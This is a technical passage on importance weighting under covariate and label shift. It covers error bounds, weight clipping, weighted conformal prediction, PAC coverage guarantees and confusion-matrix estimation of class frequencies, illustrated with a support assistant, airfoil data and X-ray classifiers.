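R_Q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ) / n )

The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which accounts for the variance. For the assistant, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 2.0 and 17.8 percentage points, so the bound is 30.8%. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest weight, would add 38.7 points. With 10,000 cases, the Bernstein bound falls to 16.8%.

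Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the error of such estimates, which also grows with the second moment of the weights. The reason is clearest when a classifier gets every case wrong, because its weighted error is then the average of the sampled weights, which has mean 1 (the true error) and variance (E_P[w²] − 1)/n.

The largest weight can be infinite even when the two distributions are almost the same. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. Their density ratio grows without limit as x increases, but it is large only at values of x that are extremely rare under both. The second moment of the weights is 1.0025, so 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of more than 997. For unbounded weights like these, Cortes and colleagues proved a bound that requires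 only a finite second moment. In its simplest form, halving the margin takes about six times as many cases instead of four.

The second moment of the weights can also be infinite. For normal distributions, this happens when the source's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the target's, because the source then produces too few extreme inputs. Cortes and colleagues simulated a classification task on either side of this limit. Weighted training soon succeeded at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training cases.

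### The effect of dimension

Small differences in many features add up to very uneven weights. Suppose source and target inputs have d independent coordinates, each normal with standard deviation 1, and the means differ by half a standard deviation in every coordinate. The density ratio is then a product of d ratios, one per coordinate, and its second moment is the product of their second moments. Each is exp(0.5²) = 1.284, so

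E_P[w²] = exp(d/4)

| Coordinates | Second moment | What a million cases are worth | Balanced error of the best domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 779,000 | 40% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 82,000 | 21% |
| 20 | 148 | 6,700 | 13% |
| 50 | 270,000 | 4 | 4% |
| 100 | 7 × 10^10 | less than one | 0.6% |

With 100 coordinates, half of all source cases have a weight below 0.000004. The average weight is still 1 because some inputs have enormous weights, but these inputs are too rare to appear in any realistic sample. The developer may not notice that they are missing, since a second moment calculated from the sample includes only the weights that occurred. According to Cortes and colleagues, the plain weights then give estimated probabilities close to zero for both an event and its opposite. They add that dividing by the sum of the weights corrects this, but the case with the largest weight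 then dominates the result.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved a related result that does not depend on normal distributions. They studied comparisons of treated and untreated people, where the two groups take the place of source and target. Their condition of strict overlap requires that the features never reveal a person's group with near certainty, which limits the density ratio in both directions. If all weights lie between 1/10 and 10 and the features are independent with standard deviation 1, their bound on the average difference in means is

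2.85 / √d

standard deviations per feature. This is 0.28 for 100 features and 0.03 for 10,000. A difference of half a standard deviation in every feature is possible for 32 features at most.

The limit is much looser if the features are strongly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that overlap is easier to satisfy when the groups differ only through a few features or a hidden category. For example, the support questions may contain thousands of different words, but as long as only the share of each topic changes, the density ratio depends on the topic alone and never exceeds 10.

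Leaving out features can restore overlap but break the covariate shift assumption. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same dilemma for treatment studies, where recording more about each person makes it more plausible that the groups are comparable, but also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two features. The source inputs fill the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, the target inputs fill the other two, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half. The source and target don't overlap, but if the developer drops either feature, the remaining one has the same distribution in both, so every weight is 1. A classifier that uses only the vertical position is right everywhere, while one that uses only the horizontal position can be right on the whole source and wrong on the whole target. Covariate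 shift no longer holds when only the horizontal position is kept, and the developer can't detect this from the source labels.

### Rare events

Weighting cannot estimate the frequency of a failure that never occurred in the test, but an upper limit on the weights still gives a guarantee. Let A be an event such as the assistant promising a refund that the company does not owe, and suppose its probability for each input is the same under P and Q. The limit of B times the source error extends to such events. With 1_A equal to 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise, and w never above B, the identity gives

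Q(A) = E_P[w · 1_A] ≤ B · E_P[1_A] = B · P(A)

Suppose A did not occur in 10,000 independent source cases. With 95% confidence, P(A) in the source is at most about 0.03%, because a more likely event would have had less than a 5% chance of never occurring. If A is at most B = 10 times as likely in the target, its probability there is at most about 0.3%. To guarantee with the same confidence that A occurs at a rate of at most one per million target cases, the developer would need about 30 million source cases without A.

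If w has no upper limit but a finite second moment, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Q(A) ≤ √( E_P[w²] · P(A) )

With a second moment of 5.26 and the same 10,000 cases, this limit is 4%. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many source cases without the event would lower the limit only tenfold, so it is a poor guarantee for rare events.

### Estimating the density ratio

So far we have assumed that the weights are known exactly, as they are if the company knows both mixes of topics. Usually the developer has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs. One way is to estimate the densities of P and Q separately and divide one by the other. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, this tends to work poorly because estimating a density is itself hard. Another way is to estimate the ratio directly.

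A domain classifier offers one way. Suppose it is trained on n_P source and n_Q target inputs and gives the probability c(x) that an input x came from the target. By Bayes' theorem, if these probabilities are correct,

w(x) = (n_P / n_Q) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With equal numbers of old and new questions, the correct probability for a legal question is 10/11, or 0.909, which gives a weight of 10. The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, as well as its decisions. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.995 gives 199, so an error of half a percentage point can double the weight. Such errors distort the largest weights most, and these already contribute most to the variance.

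Moment matching does not need a classifier. The developer chooses weights for the source cases so that the weighted averages of certain features equal their averages in the target sample. If the company requires that legal questions make up half of the weighted total, and gives all questions on a topic the same weight, it again gets weights of 10 and 0.526. This corrects only for the matched features. If the new customers also ask harder legal questions, weights based on topic will not correct for that change.

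Cortes and colleagues also analyze weights ŵ that differ from the true weights w. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most E_P[|ŵ − w|]. Suppose the company estimates the share of legal questions at 40% when it is really 50%. The weights become 8 and 0.632, and the estimated error is 9.2% instead of 11%. The bound on the bias is 20 percentage points here, but a developer who doesn't know w can't calculate it. More data from the same sources can reduce the error in the weights, but it doesn't fix missing overlap or changes in which replies are correct. Both problems can go unnoticed in a weighted estimate.

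Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, limit the problem by using few features. They weight a language model's benchmark results by a chosen profile of the questions, such as subject or difficulty, to match the mix expected in deployment. With a handful of categories, the weights are easy to estimate. The method assumes that questions with the same profile are equally hard for the model in the benchmark and in deployment, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift on the full text. They derive the theory for the deployment-weighted scores, but their experiments test only the accuracy estimates for each profile.

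### What clipping trades away

Many developers clip large weights at a chosen value θ, so that each case has weight min(w, θ). This lowers the variance but introduces bias. If the company clips the legal weight at 5, the standard deviation of its estimate falls from 3.2 to 1.6 points, but the expected estimate drops from 11% to 6%.

If w is known, the developer can still state a valid upper limit. The average clipped weight is 0.95 × 0.526 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.75, which is 0.25 below the average full weight, so clipping lowers the expected estimate by at most 25 percentage points. The developer can add these 25 points to the 6% estimate and then allow for sampling error. The resulting limit is at least 31%, which is no better than the limit from the full weights.

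In the simulated task of Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made the classifier worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation errors. Grouping the cases by weight and giving each group its average weight led to faster learning than using the original weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that a well-chosen clipping threshold can also speed up learning in kernel ridge regression, a method that fits flexible curves and penalizes complicated ones.

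Trimming removes cases outside the region of good overlap. D'Amour and colleagues note that this generally changes the question, because the result then applies only to the population that remains. Trimming can also remove most of the cases. In the example with 100 coordinates, their formula implies that at most 7% of an equal mix of source and target cases have weights between 1/10 and 10.

### When training can do without weights

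To estimate a finished system's target error from source cases, a developer needs weights or some substitute for them. Training does not always need them, as the quadratic curve showed, and recent work extends that result to more flexible models. This work usually compares methods against the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error as the data grow.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measured the difficulty of a shift by how rare source cases are near target inputs. Their transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which, around almost every target input and for every radius r,

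P(ball of radius r) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(ball of radius r)

for some positive constant C. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0, the easiest case. They analysed the nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by a vote among the k closest labelled cases, and assumed that label probabilities change gradually from one input to the next. Without any weights, the method learns at close to the minimax rate. Their limit on that rate applies even to methods that know both input distributions exactly, so perfect knowledge of w could not improve it much.

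The transfer exponent also covers shifts for which no density ratio exists. If the source is uniform over a cube and the target is uniform over a flat slice through it, a source case has zero probability of lying on the slice, so overlap fails. But γ is only 1, the difference in dimension between the cube and the slice, so source cases close to the slice are still useful as long as label probabilities change gradually. Half the HΔH-divergence for linear classifiers is at least one half in this example, which would make the bound from the previous section useless. When the source is the slice and the target is the cube, γ is infinite and source labels are of little use. γ is also infinite for normal distributions that are far enough apart. Kpotufe and Martinet conclude that such shifts may be hard for every method, not only for importance weighting.

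Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, found something similar for kernel ridge regression. If the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted method reaches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor for a large family of models. The developer has to adjust the penalty on complicated curves to the shift, but needs only an upper bound on w to do so. Simply choosing the curve with the smallest source error is not enough, although it would be without a shift. For unbounded ratios with a finite second moment, Ma and colleagues propose a version with clipped importance weights.

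These results assume that the model can represent the true relation or approximate it arbitrarily well. Gogolashvili and colleagues examined kernel ridge regression without this assumption, for example when the model allows only smooth curves and the true relation has jumps. Unweighted training then converges to the curve that fits the source best, as in the straight-line example, and finding the best curve for the target requires weights. A more flexible model reduces the difference between the two curves, which may explain why large neural networks often seem to gain little from weighting.

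## Weighted conformal prediction under a known change of inputs

Importance weights can also restore the coverage of prediction sets, such as the company's, which fell from 90% to 72% with the new customers. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how a developer who knows the density ratio w can find a suitable threshold with the same calibration cases. The promised coverage then holds on average for any number of cases and however uneven the weights are. But with few cases or very uneven weights, the sets can become uselessly large, and the coverage varies more from one calibration sample to another.

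### The weighted quantile

1. As in ordinary split conformal prediction, the developer computes the score of the correct answer in each of n calibration cases from P.
2. Each calibration case gets its density ratio w(x_i) as a weight. The new question x gets the weight w(x), and its unknown score counts as infinite.
3. The developer divides each of the n + 1 weights by their total, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
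4. The threshold q̂(x) is the lowest score for which the calibration cases with scores up to that value have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If there is no such score, the threshold is infinite.
5. The system returns every answer whose score is at most q̂(x).

With equal weights, weighted conformal prediction is the same as the ordinary method. Multiplying all weights by the same number does not change their shares of the total, so the company only needs to know that a legal question weighs 19 times as much as a billing question.

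Suppose the calibration set has 950 billing questions, each with a weight of 0.526, and 50 legal questions, each with a weight of 10. Each group then has a total weight of 500. About 76 billing and 24 legal questions have scores above the old threshold. Together they make up 10% of the calibration questions but 28% of the weight, which is also the share of new questions for which the old sets fail.

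For a new legal question, the total weight is 1,010, and the cases up to the threshold must make up at least 90% of it, or 909. The remaining 101 includes the new question's own weight of 10, so the cases above the threshold can weigh at most 91. The threshold has to rise until, for example, only 20 billing and 8 legal cases remain above it. The sets then cover about 98% of billing questions and 84% of legal ones, or 91% on average. Coverage for legal questions is still below 90% because the guarantee applies only to the average over the new mix.

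Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α under four conditions:

- the calibration cases are independent draws from P, and the new case is an independent draw from Q,
- covariate shift holds,
- overlap holds, and
- the developer uses the true density ratio or a multiple of it.

The theorem holds for any model, any score and any n, and w need not have an upper limit. A version with weights for the labels applies to label shift. Coverage can exceed the promised level by an amount that has no general limit. In the ordinary method the excess is at most 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal, but in the weighted method a single calibration case with a large weight can raise the threshold a lot.

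### Weighted exchangeability

Suppose someone shuffles the n calibration cases and the new case, and we have to guess which one is new. Without a shift, each case is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the probability density of the n + 1 cases in a particular order is the product of their densities under P, multiplied by w for the case in the last place, which is the new one. Only this last factor depends on the order. So the probability that case i is the new one is

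w(x_i) / (sum of all n + 1 weights)

If the pile contains nine billing questions and one legal question, the legal question is the new one with probability 10/14.7, or 68%. Without a shift, that probability would be 10%.

The new case's score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores, where each score's probability is its share of the total weight. With probability at least 1 − α, this draw is at most the weighted (1 − α) quantile of the scores. Averaging over all possible piles gives the theorem, except that the developer must use infinity in place of the new score.

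Replacing the new score with infinity doesn't change whether its true value is within the threshold, which is the quantile. If the true value is above the quantile, the replacement leaves the quantile unchanged. If it is at or below the quantile, the replacement can only raise the quantile, so the true value stays within it.

Tibshirani and colleagues define weighted exchangeability more generally. It requires that the joint density of the cases has the form

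w_1(z_1) · … · w_{n+1}(z_{n+1}) · g(z_1, …, z_{n+1})

where z_i is the i-th case and g does not depend on the order of the cases. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every w_i equals 1. Under covariate shift, only the new case has a different weight function. The definition also allows some dependence between cases, but the thresholds are then much harder to compute.

### When the set has to contain every answer

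If the new question's share of the total weight is larger than α, the calibration cases have a share below 1 − α, and the system has to return every possible answer. With 50 calibration cases, the calibration weights add up to about 50, so a legal question with a weight of 10 has a share of 10/60, or 17%. This is above the 10% limit for a promised coverage of 90%. To meet that limit, the calibration weights must add up to at least 90 for a legal question, which takes about 90 cases, but only 4.7 for a billing question.

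The total weight also depends on which calibration questions the developer happens to draw. If only 2 of the 90 are legal questions, the weights add up to 66, and the prediction set for every new legal question still contains all possible answers.

A prediction set that includes every possible answer always contains the correct one, so the theorem holds even when the sets are useless. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, half of all target cases have a weight above 268,000. The prediction set for such a case can exclude an answer only if the calibration weights add up to more than 2.4 million. The total weight of a million calibration cases is one million on average, and usually less.

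Weights that depend on only a few features avoid this problem, if the assumptions behind them hold. Tibshirani and colleagues describe two hospitals, only the first of which has measured an outcome that is expensive to measure. The second discloses its patients' other features, but for one sensitive trait it discloses only the proportion of patients who have it. If the other features have the same distribution in both hospitals among patients with the trait, and also among patients without it, the weights depend only on the trait. The first hospital can then calculate them from the proportion of patients with the trait at each hospital.

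### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, each with five features such as frequency and angle of attack. They split the data at random 5,000 times. Each time, they used a quarter of the data to fit a linear regression, another quarter to calibrate intervals with a nominal coverage of 90%, and the remaining half as the test set without a shift.

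They created a shifted test set by resampling from that half with probabilities proportional to

w(x) = exp(−x₁ + x₅)

where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ the logarithm of a thickness measurement. This kind of artificial shift is called an exponential tilt.

| Test set | Weights used in calibration | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
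| Shifted | true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | estimated with logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | estimated with random forests | 91.0% |

Weighting restored the average coverage, but coverage varied more from run to run. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on the unshifted data, reducing the number of calibration cases to the effective sample size of the weighted ones. Coverage then varied almost exactly as much as it had with weighting, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

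The experiment confirms the theorem in a case where its conditions hold by construction. Resampling whole cases leaves the relation between features and noise unchanged, and logistic regression is a correct model for an exponential tilt. Random forests, which don't assume this form, were less reliable. In about 2% of cases they estimated a probability of 1 that an input came from the target distribution, which would have given it an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the estimated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even then, the random forest weights sometimes gave much longer intervals than the logistic regression weights did.

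### Errors in the weights

Suppose the developer uses estimated weights ŵ, fitted on separate data and scaled so that their average under P is 1. The method then gives valid coverage for the distribution whose density ratio is ŵ, which may differ from Q. The total variation distance between the two is half the average error of the weights, so the coverage under Q is at least

1 − α − ½ E_P[ |ŵ − w| ]

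Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, attributes this bound to Lei and Candès.

If the company in the earlier example estimates the share of legal questions at 40% when it is actually 50%, the coverage guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. Actual coverage falls by less if the sets cover similar shares of both topics. For example, sets that cover 98% of billing questions and 78% of legal questions have an average coverage of 90% on the estimated mix and 88% on the true one.

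Pournaderi shows that only weight errors related to the scores affect coverage. In simulations with five features, he estimated the weights with logistic regression and a kernel method, which makes fewer assumptions about the weights' form. With the kernel method, the estimated target distribution was 19 percentage points from the true one in total variation, but this changed coverage by at most about 0.3 points at any threshold. Most of the error was in features that did not affect the scores. But a developer who doesn't know w can't measure this effect, so can't rely on it for a guarantee.

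A doubly robust correction combines the weights with a second model. For a given threshold t, let m(x) be the probability that the correct answer to x has a score of at most t, and let m̂(x) be the developer's estimate of it. The developer estimates the coverage under Q by adding two averages:

- the average of m̂(x) over unlabelled target inputs, and
- the average of ŵ(x_i) · (c_i − m̂(x_i)) over the calibration cases, where c_i is 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise.

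Under covariate shift, and if the developer fits both models on separate data, the expected error of this estimate is

E_P[ (ŵ − w) · (m − m̂) ]

The combined estimate's error is zero if either the weights or the second model is correct, and small if both are nearly correct. Suppose the true coverage is 98% for billing questions and 82% for legal questions, but the second model predicts 95% and 80%. If the company again puts the share of legal questions at 40%, the weights alone overstate average coverage by 1.6 points, and the second model alone understates it by 2.5 points. The combined estimate is 0.1 points too high.

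The developer can then choose the lowest threshold whose estimated coverage is at least 1 − α. According to Pournaderi's *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), Qiu et al. and Yang et al. have developed such methods. Their guarantees are asymptotic, meaning coverage approaches the promised level as the samples grow. This is weaker than the original theorem, which holds for any sample size but needs the true weights.

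### Coverage for the calibration sample actually drawn

Like the guarantee without a shift, the theorem's guarantee holds on average over calibration samples. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee applies to the one sample that the developer has. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample, the resulting sets have coverage of at least 1 − α. The weighted quantile does not have this property. In Pournaderi's simulations with 2,000 calibration cases and a target coverage of 95%, its coverage fell below the target for about half of the calibration samples.

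Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, limited the size of the shortfall. If no weight exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is no more than

B √( 2 ln(4/δ) / n ) + 2C √( B / n )

below the promised level. C is a constant whose value they do not give, so the formula describes how the shortfall shrinks but cannot certify a particular system. For the company, with B = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is 94 percentage points.

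Park and co-authors had already proposed two methods that give PAC guarantees, as Pournaderi explains. One uses the fact that the target probability of a score above the threshold is at most B times the source probability. To guarantee 90% coverage with B = 10, the developer ensures that at most 1% of source cases score above the threshold. To establish this with 95% confidence from 1,000 calibration cases, the developer can allow at most 4 of those cases to score above the threshold, according to an exact binomial calculation.

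Their main method is rejection sampling. The developer keeps each calibration case with probability w(x)/B, so the remaining cases are a sample from Q. The company would keep all 50 legal questions and about 50 of the 950 billing questions. With 100 cases left, at most 4 may have scores above the threshold. At least 29 cases must remain for the set to be useful, so the company needs about 290 calibration cases instead of 90. The selection is random, so two analysts with the same data will keep different cases and get different sets.

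Pournaderi instead runs the weighted quantile at a level above 1 − α. His proof uses the fact that a threshold with too little coverage must be below a fixed quantile of the target scores. This can happen only if a single average of independent terms is far from its expected value, so one concentration inequality is enough and no unknown constant remains. For large n, the required increase in the level is about

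√( 2 ln(1/δ) · V / n ), with V = α² E_P[w²] + α(1 − 2α) T

where T is the average weight among the share α of target cases with the largest weights. T replaces B in the main term, which helps when very large weights are rare in the target. The company does not benefit, because legal questions are half of the target and T is 10, the same as B. With the smaller terms included, the increase is 7.9 points for 1,000 calibration cases and 2.3 points for 10,000. The company would have to aim for 97.9% coverage to guarantee 90%, and with fewer than about 650 cases it would have to return every answer. Rejection sampling is less demanding here.

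The comparison changes if the weights are large only for a small group. Pournaderi simulated a group that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. The group's weight is 21, but at α = 0.05 the average T is only 5.2. The table shows how much wider the intervals are than those from the plain weighted quantile, for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The clipped versions cap the weights and offset the resulting bias with a higher coverage target.

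| Calibration cases | Weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Weighted quantile, clipped | Rejection sampling, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19.2% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
| 5,000 | 10.4% | 18.4% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |

Pournaderi also artificially tilted four public datasets, with largest weights between 7 and 58. Clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest valid intervals on all four, but they were still 8% to 51% wider than the plain weighted quantile's. These comparisons use known weights.

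Pournaderi proves that, for any rule that sets one threshold for all inputs, there is a distribution of scores for which, with probability at least 1/4, coverage is above or below the promised level by an amount of order √( α(1 − α) E_P[w²] / n ).

### Large samples and estimated weights

Pournaderi's paper on large samples gives the distribution of the coverage when n is large. The coverage is approximately normal around the promised level, with variance

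( α² E_P[w²] + (1 − 2α) E_Q[w · 1_M] ) / n

where 1_M is 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the company's sets cover 98% of billing and 82% of legal questions, the standard deviation is 2.8 points with 1,000 calibration cases. About 116 labelled cases from the new customers would give the same precision, fewer than the effective sample size of 190, because most misses are on the heavily weighted legal questions. About one company in twenty would end up with a coverage below 85.4%. Aiming for about 94.6% would reduce the risk of falling below 90% to roughly 5%. This is less than the 97.9% above, but it relies on an approximation that has no guarantee at a given sample size.

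Coverage converges at the usual rate, where four times as many cases halve the error, only if the weights have a finite second moment. With heavier-tailed weights, coverage still approaches the target level, but more slowly. In one example in the paper, halving the error takes about eight times as many cases.

Estimating the weights can raise or lower the variance of the coverage. If the developer fits the weights on separate data, their sampling error usually adds to the variance. If the developer includes the calibration inputs in the fit, the variance can be lower than with the true weights. Suppose the calibration sample contains 60 legal questions instead of the expected 50. Their true weight of 10 would give them more than half of the total weight, while a weight based on their actual frequency would be 8.3 and give them exactly half. In a simulation with 2,000 calibration cases, reusing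 the calibration inputs with 8,000 unlabelled target inputs gave a variance 3% lower than with the true weights, while using separate source data with 2,000 target inputs gave a variance 7% higher. These results assume that the developer chose the right kind of formula for the weights.

A developer with a small labelled sample from the target can also check the assumptions. If covariate shift holds and the weights are correct, the weighted calibration scores and the target scores should have the same distribution, apart from sampling error. Pournaderi proposes a test for this. A clear difference means that the weights are wrong or the correct answers have changed, but finding no difference does not prove that the assumptions hold. For example, if a forecast used to be one hour too high and is now one hour too low, its absolute error is the same, so a test based on absolute error cannot detect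 the change.

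## Label shift and the correction of class frequencies

Under label shift, each label y has a single weight, w(y) = Q(y)/P(y), whereas under covariate shift the weights depend on the inputs. The developer can observe inputs from both distributions but has no labels from the target. It can still estimate the label weights, because a change in how often each label occurs also changes the mix of inputs. If pneumonia becomes more common, for example, a hospital will see more X-rays that look like pneumonia.

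Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, so the target inputs are a mixture of the old classes:

Q(x) = Σ Q(y) · P(x | y)

Labelled source cases provide information about P(x | y), and unlabelled target inputs about Q(x). Only the target class frequencies Q(y) are unknown. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) requires the class distributions to be linearly independent, so that only one set of frequencies is consistent with Q(x). With two classes, this means that their inputs have different distributions. With three classes, the condition can also fail when inputs of the third class look like an even mix of the other two, because a target with only the third class then looks the same as one with equal shares of the first two.

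### Estimating the frequencies from a confusion matrix

Estimating the distribution of whole X-ray images would be very hard. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid this by replacing each input x with a classifier's answer ŷ. They call the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's answers. The answer depends only on x, so if the inputs within a class stay the same, so do the classifier's answers for that class. Hence

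Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ | y) · Q(y) = Σ P(ŷ, y) · w(y)

The numbers P(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, which gives the share of source cases with each combination of answer and correct label. If μ lists how often the classifier gives each answer on the target, the equation becomes μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ. The developer estimates C from labelled source cases not used for training, and μ from unlabelled target inputs.

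The method has three requirements:

- label shift holds,
- every class in the target also occurs in the source, and
- the confusion matrix is invertible.

The classifier may be inaccurate or biased. Lipton and colleagues justify the first requirement with examples such as diseases that cause symptoms.

Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. At a new hospital, it flags 34% of patients. If π is the share with pneumonia there, then

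0.34 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

so π is 0.14/0.7, or 20%. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for patients with pneumonia and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the others. The raw share of 34% is much too high because nearly half of the flagged patients are false alarms.

With these weights, the developer can use source cases to estimate the classifier's error at the new hospital, which rises from 15% to 18%. The developer can also correct individual predictions. A flagged patient has an 82% chance of having pneumonia in the source, but only a 53% chance at the new hospital.

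A class that appears in the new data but not in the source data distorts the estimate. Suppose 20% of the new patients have pneumonia, 70% are healthy, and 10% have another lung disease, missing from the source data, that the classifier always flags. The classifier then flags 42% of patients, and the estimated pneumonia rate is 31% instead of 20%.

### When the flag rates are close together

With two classes, the estimate is the flagged share minus the flag rate for negatives, divided by the difference between the two flag rates. Any error in the flagged share is divided by that difference too. The table shows the result, assuming the flag rates are known exactly, for 1,000 target patients, 20% of whom have pneumonia.

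| Flag rate, pneumonia | Flag rate, no pneumonia | Expected share flagged | Standard deviation of the estimated pneumonia rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 34% | 2 points |
| 60% | 40% | 44% | 8 points |
| 55% | 45% | 47% | 16 points |
| 51% | 49% | 49.4% | 79 points |

If the flag rates are equal, the matrix has no inverse and every pneumonia rate fits the data. In practice the developer also has to estimate the flag rates, which adds error.

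For any number of classes, Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the weights that is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of C, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. This singular value is 0.5 for a perfect classifier on balanced classes, 0.35 for the X-ray classifier and 0.05 for one with flag rates of 55% and 45%. The developer can estimate it from source data and choose a classifier for which it is larger. The bound is too loose to guarantee that the weights are accurate. With 10,000 labelled source cases, 10,000 target inputs and the constants in the proof, it allows the X-ray weights to be off by about 1.7, which is more than either weight.

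Sampling error can also make a weight negative. If the classifier flagged 18% of the new patients, the estimated pneumonia rate would be −3%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero before they retrain a classifier.

### The likelihood method

The confusion matrix counts a patient with an estimated pneumonia probability of 51% the same as one with 99%. The likelihood method uses the probabilities themselves. It looks for the label frequencies under which the observed target inputs are most likely. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, trace it to Saerens and co-authors, who published it in 2002 with the following procedure:

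1. Start with the label frequencies of the source.
2. Adjust the class probabilities of each target input to the current frequencies, using Bayes' theorem.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target inputs to get new frequencies, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the X-ray classifier reports only two probabilities of pneumonia, 82% for flagged patients and 11% for the rest, and both are correct in the source. The first round gives a pneumonia rate of 35% at the new hospital, the second gives 28%, and further rounds approach 20%. This limit matches the estimate from the confusion matrix because the two probabilities contain no more information than the flags.

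The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that among source cases assigned the same probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies. If the classifier assigned 99% to flagged patients and 1% to the rest, the method would estimate a pneumonia rate of 34%, close to the raw share of flags. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from the probabilities, is invertible.

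In their experiments on simulated data and two sets of small images, the likelihood method's mean squared error could be two to ten times lower than that of black-box shift estimation. The advantage disappeared when they gave the likelihood method only the information in the confusion matrix, so it came from using finer probabilities. But Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that calibration across all classes is hard to guarantee. Estimating from the confusion matrix is less precise but requires weaker assumptions.

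### Prediction sets with a weight for each candidate label

Podkopaev and Ramdas adapt weighted conformal prediction to label shift. Each calibration case gets the weight of its label, but the new case's label is unknown, so its weight is too. For each candidate label y, the method therefore gives the new case the weight w(y), computes the weighted threshold, and includes y in the set if its score is at most that threshold. For the correct label, this is the test that weighted exchangeability justifies, so the set contains that label with probability at least 1 − α.

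The difference between candidates matters most when the calibration set is small. Suppose it has five patients with pneumonia and five without, so their weights add up to 10. For the candidate "pneumonia", the new patient's share of the total weight is 0.4/10.4, or 4%. For "no pneumonia", it is 1.6/11.6, or 14%. This is more than the 10% allowed under a 90% coverage guarantee, so every prediction set must include "no pneumonia", whatever the X-ray looks like, but may leave out "pneumonia".

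The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases if the weights are the true ones. When the weights are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage converges to the promised level as the samples used to estimate them grow.

They tested both versions on white wines with three quality ratings. The class shares were 10%, 40% and 50% in the source and 40%, 50% and 10% in the target. They used about 100 wines for calibration and estimated the weights by black-box shift estimation from about 700 labelled source wines and 1,000 unlabelled target wines. Coverage was well below the promised level without weights, close to it with the true weights, and slightly lower with estimated weights than with the true ones. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) likewise found that estimated weights restored the coverage lost to label shift, in its case for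 continuous labels.

### Guarantees that include the error in the weights

A guarantee at a given sample size has to account for the error in the estimated weights. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2023) compute a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and for how often the classifier predicts each label on the target. They solve μ = C w by Gaussian elimination, carrying the upper and lower limits through each step to get an interval for each weight. They then use rejection sampling to find a threshold that is valid as long as the true weights lie in these intervals, which gives a PAC guarantee on the target.

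With 1,000 labelled source cases, 1,000 target inputs and 95% confidence, the intervals for the X-ray classifier are roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for pneumonia and 1.3 to 2.0 for no pneumonia. With flag rates of 55% and 45%, the same sample sizes give no usable intervals, because the method divides by a lower limit that is negative.

Si and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of images, health records and news articles, with 100 repetitions each. It met the PAC guarantee every time, while methods that treated the estimated weights as exact did not. One test used health survey data in which the more common label fell from 94% to 63.6%. Even with 42,000 labelled source cases and 42,000 unlabelled target cases, methods that ignored the uncertainty in the weights did not meet the guarantee. The new method usually produced smaller sets than the only other method that met the guarantee, but not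 when the shift was small and data were limited.

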